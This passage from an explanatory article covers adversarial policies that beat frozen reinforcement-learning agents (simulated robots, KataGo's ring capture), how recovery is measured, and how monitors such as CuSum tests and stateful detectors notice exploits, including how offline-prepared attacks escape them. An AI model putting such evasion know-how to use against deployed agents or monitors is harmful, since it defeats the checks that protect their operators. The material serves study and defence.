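# Fast adaptation after exploitation: how trained agents can recover from discovered weaknesses

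## Why a fixed policy can be beaten again and again

Fast adaptation after exploitation is a trained agent's ability to recover quickly once an opponent has found a reliable way to make it fail. An agent lacks this ability by default if its training stops before release. It plays its thousandth game with the same policy as its first, no matter how many it has lost, so an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it.

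The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the positions of a robot's joints or of the stones on a board, and chooses an action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights, the numbers inside it, determine how likely each action is. An episode is a complete game or task, made of many time steps. The agent also receives a number called a reward, which in some games comes only at the end, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A training algorithm runs many episodes and adjusts the weights to make actions that tended to precede high reward more likely. When training stops, the weights no longer change, so the policy is fixed.

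Many of the best-known systems of this kind play two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Developers commonly train them through self-play, in which the agent plays copies or past versions of itself. The agent spends its whole training against an opponent that is trying to beat it, which is a reason to expect it to become hard to exploit. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. In a zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit a player at equilibrium. But the convergence proofs generally require the game to be transitive, or nearly so, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. In a non-transitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, self-play can cycle, with each new version beating the last one and losing to an older one.

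### What the attacker gains when the victim stops learning

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, asked how well self-play protects an agent against an opponent trained only to beat it. They call the agent under attack the victim and the opponent the adversary. The adversary can take only the actions that the game allows any player, and the attacker cannot tamper with the victim's sensors or look at its weights. Similarly, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera's pixels, and a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter anyone else's. The attacker can, however, practice against the victim without limit. The victim's policy stays fixed throughout, as it would if a company tested a model, froze it and released it.

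That last assumption does most of the work, and a little notation shows why. The starting point is a two-player Markov game,

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

where α marks the adversary and ν the victim. S is the set of states the game can be in, and each player has a set of actions A. The transition function T gives the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and both players' actions. Each player has a reward function R.

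While both players are learning, this is an awkward problem for either of them. An action that worked in a certain state last week may fail in the same state today, because the other player has changed in the meantime. Freezing the victim removes the difficulty. In any state s the victim now draws its action from one unchanging distribution, written π_ν(· | s), and the attacker can treat that draw as one more piece of chance in the environment, like the bounce of a ball. With the victim's policy folded in, the adversary's transitions and reward become

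$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

Averaging over the victim's possible actions makes the disappearance of the second player explicit:

$$P_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The left-hand side contains a state, an action and a next state, but no opponent, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent problem that standard reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for. The attacker runs one of these algorithms to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, Σ γᵗR′_α, where the discount factor γ (0.99 in the experiments) makes later rewards count for slightly less.

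Suppose a frozen victim plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of a quarter of a point per game. An attacker who tries each move a few hundred times will discover this and can keep exploiting it for as long as the games go on. If the victim played scissors more often in response to its losses, paper would soon lose its advantage.

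The attacker does not have to understand the victim. Even someone who knew the physics of the game perfectly would not know T_α, because it depends on the victim's hidden policy, but a learning algorithm can find good actions by playing. This argument shows only that the attacker's target does not change. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is a weakness worth finding and how long the search will take.

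### Winning by lying on the ground

Gleave and colleagues used victim agents that a team at OpenAI had already trained and released, and that were considered state of the art for their kind. The agents control simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line behind a blocker. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Each agent observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

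The victims had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as any victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Each adversary started as a randomly initialised network and learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its only reward came at the end of each episode and was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

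In a December 2020 conversation with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gleave recalled expecting the method to fail, because a beginner rewarded only for beating an expert may never get a reward. A co-author, Michael Dennis, kept trying until it worked.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal opponent from self-play. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, never standing up, and the runner fell over although nothing was in its way. The slides of a talk by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Policies*, give matching figures for the other humanoid games.

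| Game and victim | Normal opponent wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass, runner | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend, kicker | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans, wrestler | 71% | 63% |

Sumo is the exception, partly because of its rules. An adversary that falls over loses immediately, so the adversaries learned to kneel in the middle of the arena instead of lying down. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary, but the tactic worked against the other two only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents succeeded. The attack did even worse in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suspected this was because the adversary controlled fewer joint measurements, 15 for the ants compared with 24 for the humanoids. But a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple, as Gleave acknowledged to Filan, so the comparison cannot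 settle the cause.

In most of the games, strange behaviour alone did little harm to the victims. Gleave and colleagues tested whether it would confuse networks that had only ever met competent opponents by pitting the victims against one policy that moved at random and another that did not move at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. They won 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, so the contrast with the adversary is weaker there, though a goalkeeper also wins whenever the kicker fails to score. The adversary had found particular postures that set off a particular failure, and recordings of activity inside the victims' networks supported this explanation.

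In the most telling test, the researchers replaced the part of the victim's observation that reports the opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and left the weights alone. In You Shall Not Pass, this masked victim won 99% of its games against the adversary that had beaten the unmasked victim 86% of the time. So the runner already had the skill to win, and it had been losing because it could see the adversary. But against a normal blocker, which does get in the way, masking raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%.

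These results form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the normal victim, the normal victim narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the masked victim, and the masked victim beats the adversary. This loop helps to explain how self-play could miss the weakness. Gleave told Filan that when the team kept training the normal opponents against the frozen victims, the opponents did not improve. Each pair had settled into a local equilibrium, where neither side could gain from a small change of policy, but a network trained from random weights reached a region that neither had visited. Gleave's best guess was that the victims had learned useful but brittle cues. A kicker might learn to adjust its step according to which way the goalkeeper is leaning, and a goalkeeper in an impossible pose would then cause an adjustment large enough to upset the kicker's balance.

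### A stronger victim

The simulated robots were competent but not masters of soccer or sumo, as Gleave conceded in the interview. It was not yet known whether the attack would work on a strong system. Gleave expected it to be much harder against a program that looks several moves ahead, because the attacker must fool the program even after it has worked out the consequences of a bad move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied the question using KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They again trained an adversary against a frozen victim, but this adversary could also query KataGo's network about any position. Their best adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human player. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large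 ring of stones and then captures the ring. Gleave's expectation about search was partly right, since the adversary's win rate fell to 72% over 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The attack also took far more computing power than the robot attack, about 14% of what had gone into training KataGo. Even so, the adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

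One of the co-authors, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked bot running KataGo. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. People had played against KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

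Wang and colleagues also tracked KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning during these games. The estimate stayed above 99% for most of a game, then collapsed, often a single move before the capture. By the end, the program correctly evaluated its position as lost, but it did not carry that information into the next game, where the same ring could form again.

### Amnesia

In conversation with Filan, Gleave expressed some sympathy for the exploited agents and compared them to a chess player who gets amnesia after every game and keeps facing the same opponent. The opponent could try different ideas until one reliably provoked a serious blunder, then use it in every game. Most people could probably be beaten this way if they didn't remember their earlier games. A frozen agent has the same problem as the amnesiac because it keeps its skill but remembers nothing of the game it has just played.

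The comparison suggests that a good defence should ensure an exploit works only briefly. This is a more modest aim than ridding an agent of every weakness before release. That may be impossible, and testing cannot show that it has happened, since there is always another attack to try. As Gleave put it, "maybe you can fool them once", after which the agent should recognise the mistake and learn from it.

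Unlike the older standard, this one does not promise to prevent the first loss. An attacker who can run a private copy of the victim can perfect an exploit there, so the deployed agent gets no warning and loses the first game. Learning afterwards limits how often the exploit works. That may be enough for a game or a long series of small trades but far too little for a car, where the first failure can kill someone.

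The other difficulty, and the one Gleave stressed, is speed. Reinforcement learning could in principle supply the missing memory, because the victim could keep training against whoever is beating it, but it learns slowly. The adversaries in the 2019 experiments needed 20 million time steps to learn their one trick. If a match of robot soccer lasted a thousand time steps, that would be 20,000 matches. A victim that needed anything similar to unlearn its mistake would lose thousands of games in the process. In the 2019 paper, further training did protect the victim against the original adversary, but not against a newly trained one, and this was in the laboratory, where there was no limit on the number of defeats.

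Gleave told Filan that work on a defence based on rapid adaptation was under way. The team had nothing ready to share but hoped to have a preprint within a few months.

Gleave's curriculum vitae, whose latest research entries date from 2024, lists no paper on rapid adaptation as a defence. The published defences take a different approach. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) attributes the failure of earlier defences to too little variety among training opponents, and its remedy is to train the agent against a population of opponents before deployment. The abstract of Gleave's doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes adversarial training as ineffective and population-based training as a partial defence that increases the computation an attack requires but does not prevent it. The abstract also reports that searching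 further ahead helps, but does not mention rapid adaptation.

Nearly four years after the interview, researchers from the same circle were still proposing the idea as something to try. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a study with Gleave among its senior authors, and found that newly trained adversaries could beat all of them. Their suggestions for future work include an online defence, which would update the victim while its adversaries are still learning to exploit it. None of these sources explains what happened to the 2020 project, so the lack of reported results is poor evidence that the approach failed.

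## What recovery from an exploit means and how it is measured

An agent that defends itself by adapting will lose at least one game to a new exploit before it recovers. Recovery has three stages. First, a person or a monitoring program must detect that an opponent is exploiting the agent. The agent or its developer must then find a repair, such as new weights, a different policy from a prepared set, or a memory entry that changes the agent's next choice. Finally, the repair must reach the agent that is playing.

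The stages are slow for different reasons. A run of bad luck can look like an exploit, so noticing one takes several games. Finding a repair usually requires learning, which may take thousands of games. Deploying the repair takes almost no time for a program that changes its own policy between games, but the maker of a self-driving car would want to test a new policy first. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Some agents merge the stages by updating after every game, so they can start repairing a weakness before anyone has recognised an attack.

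### Losses, time, variants and retained skill

The most direct measure is the number of losses before recovery. Let w₀ be the agent's usual win rate and w_t its chance of winning the t-th game after the exploitation begins. If performance returns to normal after τ games, the exploit has cost

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} (w_0 - w_t)$$

extra losses. Only the excess counts, because the agent would have lost some of these games anyway. The runner in You Shall Not Pass won 53% of its games against the normal blocker and 14% against the adversary, so each exploited game cost it 0.39 of a win on average. If its win rate stayed at 14% until a repair arrived, a recovery lasting 21 games would cost about 8 extra losses, and one lasting 20,000 games about 7,800.

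Recovery time is τ, or the same interval in hours. Measuring it requires a rule for when performance counts as restored. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) study a poker agent that adjusts to opponents whose style changes, and compare it with a frozen reference policy. They date recovery to the first hand after the change at which the agent's rolling advantage over the frozen policy stays positive for a set number of consecutive hands, so that one lucky hand doesn't count. This standard would be lenient for an exploited agent, because the frozen policy keeps losing. A runner that had improved from 14% to 20% would pass. A stricter rule would require the win rate to return to within a few points of w₀. Hu and colleagues also record the maximum drawdown, the largest fall in total winnings from an earlier peak, which matters to any player who can run out of money.

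An agent may stop losing to one exploit and still lose to a slightly altered form of it, so recovery is also measured by how often variants of the exploit succeed. Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo that its developer had trained on positions from the ring-capturing attack. The original adversary never beat this version. After further training against it, the adversary won 92% of games by changing its strategy only slightly, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. A test against the original adversary alone would have suggested a complete recovery. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation an attacker needs to train a winning adversary.

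The last measure is how much skill the agent keeps against normal opponents. Blinding the runner to its opponent's position would fix the weakness almost instantly, but the masked runner lost most of its games against the normal blocker. Further training can do similar damage through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network learns something new. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the normal blocker, the normal blocker's win rate rose by 9 percentage points, to 57%. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) calls the corresponding measure performance maintenance, which compares an agent's results on old tasks before and after it learns new ones.

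### Exploitability and regret

Game theory has an older measure of weakness. The exploitability of a policy is how much worse it does against its worst-case opponent than an optimal policy would. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write it for player i as

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)), \qquad b(\pi_i) = \arg\min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

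Here v_i(π_i, π_{−i}) is the player's expected result when it uses policy π_i and its opponent uses π_{−i}. The best response b(π_i) is the opponent's policy that minimizes this result, and the game value v_i* is what an optimal player can guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors the game value is 0. The player described earlier, who chooses rock half the time, loses a quarter of a point per game to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 1/4.

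In large games nobody can compute the best response, because that would require searching the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. A trained adversary still gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the worst possible opponent is at least as damaging as any that has been found. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and perfect play gives both sides an even chance, the adversary that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1.

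That number makes KataGo look almost as bad as a player can be. Timbers and colleagues illustrate the problem with two chess programs that are both maximally exploitable, a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play and one that always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs to learn the exploit. Exploitability is also a poor fit for measuring recovery because it describes one fixed policy. An adapting agent may have a serious weakness at every moment but lose little if it changes faster than opponents can find the next one.

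Regret takes the whole series of games into account. It is the reward lost over T episodes compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight:

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

where a_t is the agent's choice in episode t and r_t(a) is the reward that choice a would have earned. If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode approaches zero, and the agent eventually does about as well as the best fixed choice. A later section on switching among prepared policies covers the guarantees that particular algorithms offer.

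The formula assumes that the opponent would have acted in the same way whatever the agent did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when this is false. They propose policy regret, which compares the agent's result with what it would have earned if it had made the same choice from the start and the opponent had reacted:

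$$P_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a, a, \ldots, a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)\right].$$

The reward in each episode now depends on the agent's whole history of choices, so regret and policy regret can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker opens with paper and afterwards plays whatever beats the victim's most frequent move so far. Against the player who favours rock, it will play paper nearly every time, and after 100 games the victim will be about 25 points down. Constant scissors would have scored 100 against those same paper moves, so the regret is about 125. But if the victim had played constant scissors, the attacker would have switched to rock after the first game, and the victim would have won that game and lost the other 99. That total of −98 is the best any constant move could have achieved. The policy regret is therefore about −73, which means the victim's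 mixed play did better than repeating any single move.

Policy regret is the more relevant measure for an exploited agent, because its opponent reacts to its moves, but it is also harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that, if the player's first move was wrong, punishes the player in every later round, regardless of how the player changes its behaviour.

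### Games and hours

Researchers use "fast" to mean either that a method needs few samples (games or time steps) or that it takes little time to run. Each robot adversary trained on the equivalent of 20,000 matches in about eight hours, or one match every 1.4 seconds. If physical robots took a minute per match, the same training would occupy one pair of robots for two weeks.

A slow learner can therefore recover quickly if its developer can reproduce the exploit in a simulator. The agent in the field loses only the games that it plays during the wait. If Δ is the number of extra losses per exploited game, n the number of exploited games needed to notice the problem, and λ the number of exploited games per hour, then

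$$L \approx \Delta\,[\,n + \lambda\,(t_{\text{repair}} + t_{\text{use}})\,].$$

At the runner's rates, an eight-hour repair adds about 3 losses if one game per hour is exploited, and about 31,000 if 10,000 are. Without a simulator, the agent has to train on games in the field, so the number of games it needs to recover directly determines the losses. Even with a simulator, the developer has to build an opponent that behaves like the attacker, because the developer has recordings of the attacker's games but usually not its policy.

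This kind of recovery resembles what Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) call continuous adaptation in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. The agent has a single task that keeps changing, for example because its opponent is learning, and it must adjust during use with only a few games between changes. In lifelong learning, an agent meets a series of different tasks and tries to use what it learned on old ones to master new ones, without forgetting the old. The standard measures of lifelong learning describe how much experience a system needs and what it retains. *L2Explorer* (2022), a test environment for such systems, measures sample efficiency relative to an expert trained on one task alone. An exploited agent must adapt as quickly as in continuous adaptation, but it must also avoid forgetting, as in lifelong learning, because it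 still faces its normal opponents.

### Signs that an opponent has found an exploit

A fall in the win rate is the most direct sign of an exploit, and a monitor can detect it without access to the agent's network. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, developed a test for fixed agents that are already in use. They note that training may take millions of episodes, but a monitor should often detect a change within tens of episodes, and a critical failure before the episode ends. This is difficult because rewards within an episode depend on one another and their usual size varies as the episode proceeds. Greenberg and Mannor first record many normal episodes to learn these patterns. Their test then uses the patterns to weight each time step and raises an alarm when the weighted sum of rewards is too low. In simulated control tasks,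 it was often far more likely to detect a fall than standard tests were. The researchers caused these falls by altering conditions such as gravity or the robot's mass, and an opponent may cause subtler changes.

Activity inside the agent's network may give an earlier warning. Gleave and colleagues recorded the victims' activations, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes an observation, over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a density model, which describes how common different combinations of activations are, to games against one normal opponent. The model was a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions over 128 activation values. Activations during games against the adversary were the least likely under the model.

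A monitor could raise an alarm whenever this likelihood dropped, perhaps before the runner hit the ground, but it would also raise false alarms over harmless opponents, because the model detects unfamiliar games whether or not they are dangerous. Activations against an opponent that moved at random were almost as unusual as those against an attacker, although the random opponent was harmless in most of the games. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those against the random one. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proves that an attacker who departs only slightly from normal behaviour also keeps the states of the game close to normal, so the monitor could miss such an attacker.

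Monitoring can also start before the exploit works, if the attacker has to develop it on the deployed system. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies this for image classifiers, which attackers can fool with slightly altered pictures. An attacker who cannot see the network's weights typically finds the right alteration by submitting a long series of nearly identical images. The series can reveal the attack even though each image may look innocent, so the defence is "stateful", meaning that it keeps a record across queries. It stores each user's recent images in compressed form, measures the average distance between a new image and its nearest neighbours in the store, and flags the user if the distance is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it. The service cancels flagged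 accounts, and the researchers measure the defence by how many accounts an attacker uses up before succeeding.

According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), later defences of this type have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced one of these defences, criticises the original detector for clearing its memory after every alarm, which helps a persistent attacker with several accounts. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that no record of queries can reveal an attack prepared entirely offline. This is a serious gap for game-playing agents. An adversary that practised for thousands of matches against the deployed agent would leave an obvious record, but one that practised on a private copy would leave none before its first real win.

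A change in the opponent's behaviour is another clue. Hu and colleagues compare the opponent's recent actions with its long-run habits, and trust the old record less when the two differ greatly. Detecting attacks on language models raises separate problems, which are discussed along with the repair of those models.

### How 21 games can be enough

A monitor that tracks only wins and losses has to distinguish an exploit from bad luck. The standard tool is a sequential test, which is updated after every game and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald introduced the best-known version in the 1940s. For each result, it divides the probability under one hypothesis by the probability under the other, then adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. The test ends when the sum crosses an upper or a lower threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024)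 explains that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and each hypothesis gives them a fixed distribution.

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses about all the games since it began, but a monitor does not know when an exploit will start. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe a variant for this case called CuSum, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a score C that starts at zero. If a result x has probability p(x) in normal play and q(x) under the exploit, then game n, with result x_n, changes the score to

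$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad \ell_n = \log q(x_n) - \log p(x_n).$$

Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long history of success does not delay the alarm.

The runner normally wins 53% of its games, but only 14% when exploited. A loss therefore adds log(0.86/0.47), or 0.60, to the score, and a win subtracts 1.33. With an alarm threshold of log 1,000, or 6.91, false alarms come at least 1,000 normal games apart on average. Twelve straight losses are enough to raise the score from zero past the threshold.

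The expected delay depends on how much evidence a typical exploited game provides. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are:

$$I = 0.86\,\log\frac{0.86}{0.47} + 0.14\,\log\frac{0.14}{0.53} \approx 0.333.$$

Dividing the threshold by the evidence per game gives 6.91 / 0.333, or about 21 games. The same arithmetic applies to Wald's test with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000. The formula is approximate, though more accurate at stricter false-alarm levels, so the true average could differ by a few games. Over 21 games the runner would lose about 18 times, compared with 10 in normal play. If a repair took as many games as the adversary's training, noticing the exploit would take about a thousandth of the recovery time.

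Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 7 games to the detection delay. The monitor's designer doesn't need to know the exploited win rate exactly. If the designer guesses 30% and the true rate is 14%, the delay rises to about 26 games. The size of the drop in win rate matters much more. A drop from 53% to 43% takes about 345 games to detect, so an attacker who wins only slightly more often than usual can stay hidden far longer, but gains less per game. The calculation treats games as independent and assumes that the agent's usual opponents stay equally strong. A stronger opponent who uses no exploit would trigger the same alarm.

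### Six premises of the case for adaptation

A defence based on adaptation needs more than easy detection. The full argument for it depends on six premises, and evidence could show any of them to be false in a particular application.

1. **Training before release leaves some exploits.** A calculation showing that the agent's exploitability is zero would refute this, but such calculations are possible only in fairly small games. Timbers and colleagues describe one form of two-player poker, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, as barely feasible. In larger games the closest thing to a refutation would be an agent that withstood newly trained adversaries even when they had far more computation than any realistic attacker.
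2. **Exploitation leaves an observable sign.** This fails if the attacker can do the damage while results, activations and records all stay within their normal ranges, or if the sign appears too late to act on. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was a poor sign, because it collapsed too late. The final score was a good one.
3. **Somebody will try the exploit again.** An attacker who needs only one success would refute this, and so would one who uses each exploit once and then moves on to an unrelated weakness.
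4. **The repair covers variants.** The evidence against this would be an attacker who regains most of the old win rate by slightly changing the exploit, and who can do so more cheaply than the defender can produce the next repair.
5. **The repair arrives before the losses become unacceptable.** To test this, the agent's owner has to set a limit on L in advance. The premise fails when the losses pass the limit. If noticing alone uses up the limit, even an instant repair would come too late.
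6. **The repair opens no worse weakness.** Either a large loss of skill against normal opponents or a new and more damaging exploit would refute this. So would an opponent who could steer the adaptation by changing its play on purpose, a problem with a section of its own.

If training removes every exploit, or nobody ever repeats one, adaptation is unnecessary. If any of the other premises fails, a defence may still be needed, but adaptation will not provide it. Even when all six premises hold, stopping the agent is a simpler alternative. Greenberg and Mannor include halting the agent and returning to manual control among the possible responses to an alarm. Learning during an attack is attractive mainly where stopping would do more harm than letting losses continue until the repair is ready.

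### A goalkeeper, a payment and a fleet

The argument looks best when individual losses are small and frequent. Suppose a robot goalkeeper normally stops 80% of penalties, as the ordinary goalkeeper in Kick and Defend did, and a kicker discovers a shot that cuts this to 20%. Every goal is visible, and the kicker has an obvious reason to repeat the shot. A CuSum test with the same false-alarm level detects such a large fall after about 8 penalties, during which the goalkeeper concedes 5 extra goals. If the team can tolerate 100 extra goals over a season, the goalkeeper can face about 167 exploited penalties, which leaves nearly 160 after detection to find and deploy a repair.

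A method that needs to practise on 20,000 real penalties fails this test by a factor of more than 100, while one that needs 100 would pass. Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained agents to adapt, and in most cases the agents could raise their win rates within about 100 episodes. However, their opponents were improving through ordinary self-play and were not searching for a weakness. The goalkeeper would also have to stop slightly different shots and still stop the ones it could stop before.

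Adaptation does almost nothing for an agent that makes a single irreversible payment. If a fraudster persuades it to send the money to the wrong account, the first exploit causes the entire loss. Average regret is also misleading here. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual guarantees allow arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as average regret approaches zero. They instead score an agent by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99% chance at every step has a high average but only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100 steps.

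Their remedy is to let the agent consult a mentor, such as a human supervisor. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking constantly or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But it can gradually ask less if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation applies to similar ones. An agent making a single payment has no time to learn to act without the mentor, so it should ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. A warning helps the payment agent only if it comes before the transfer, which rules out any test based on results. Unusual activations or an unfamiliar request could still provide a warning, unless the fraudster makes the request look ordinary.

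A fleet of 10,000 robots that share one policy and pool their experience is harder to judge. Suppose each robot plays one game per hour, with the runner's win rates. A separate CuSum test for each robot, set as before, could raise up to ten false alarms per hour across the fleet. Halme and Koivunen discuss this problem of multiple comparisons, which arises when monitoring many data streams at once. Limiting the whole fleet to about one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires raising each robot's threshold to log 10⁷, which increases detection time from 21 games to about 48. If an attacker strikes every robot at once, a test on the fleet's average results is much quicker, since the first hour would supply more than enough evidence. But if the attacker targets one robot in a hundred, the fleet's win rate falls only from 53% to 52.6%, and the same test would take about 53 hours.

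Pooling helps most against an attacker who moves from robot to robot. The first victim may lose dozens of games, but the other 9,999 robots can receive the repair before they meet the attacker. In a simultaneous attack, pooling shortens the repair time but doesn't reduce the number of games needed. A repair that needs 20,000 games takes two hours, and the fleet suffers about 7,800 extra losses, less than one per robot. That may be tolerable if a loss means a dropped parcel. If each loss injures somebody, the total matters, however low the average. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) interprets summed regret as the total amount of irreversible damage.

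Because the robots share a policy, one exploit works against all of them, and a faulty repair reaches all of them too. The owner could try the repair on 100 robots first, but if all the robots were attacked at once, a ten-hour trial would leave the other 9,900 exposed and cause about 38,600 extra losses.

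## Why reinforcement learning needs so many games

A monitor may detect an exploit within 21 games, but ordinary training may need tens of thousands of games to repair it because of how reinforcement learning turns results into new weights. Most of the reasons can be seen in a policy-gradient update, the kind of step that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses and that produced the robot adversaries.

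### A policy-gradient update

Let θ stand for all the weights of the policy and τ for the complete record of one game. The algorithm tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau),$$

where P_θ(τ) is the probability of that record and R(τ) is the reward at the end. Nobody can list every possible game, so the sum is no use for calculation. However, the identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest, into an average over games that the agent can play:

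$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(R(\tau) - b)\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The logarithm splits the probability of a game into separate terms for the agent's actions, the opponent's actions and the physics. Only the agent's terms contain θ, so the others have zero gradient, and the method works without any knowledge of the rules or the opponent. The baseline b, for example the average result so far, makes each estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient.

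The agent plays a batch of games. For every action the agent took, the algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make that action more likely in that state, and multiplies it by how far the game's result was above or below the baseline. It adds these changes together and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. After a win, every action in the game becomes slightly more likely, including the bad ones.

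Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries on batches of 16,384 time steps. If a game lasted 500 steps, for example, a batch would contain about 33 games. The algorithm made 16 small adjustments to the weights from each batch, then discarded the batch and collected another. Training an adversary took about 1,220 batches.

### One result for 500 actions

A reward at the end of a game carries no information about which of the 500 actions earned it. Suppose one action decided the game and the other 499 made no difference. The decisive action pushes the weights in a consistent direction, while the others push them in random directions that cancel out only over many games. If all the pushes are about equally large, their sum is about 22 (√500) times as noisy as a single push. Averaging over n games reduces noise by a factor of √n, so the agent needs roughly 500 times as many games as it would with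 one action per game.

PPO reduces this cost by training a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come. If V(s) is the prediction in state s, then the change in prediction after an action is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

An action gets credit if the critic's prediction of the result improves soon afterward. With the settings Gleave and colleagues used, an improvement 17 steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A good critic therefore narrows the search for the actions that affected the result from the whole game to a few dozen actions.

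But an exploited agent may not have a good critic. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances, for instance, collapsed too late to be useful. A critic with the same fault would attribute the loss mostly to the last few moves, when the game was already lost. It would first have to learn that the earlier positions were bad, which takes more games.

### Noise, stale data and undiscovered replies

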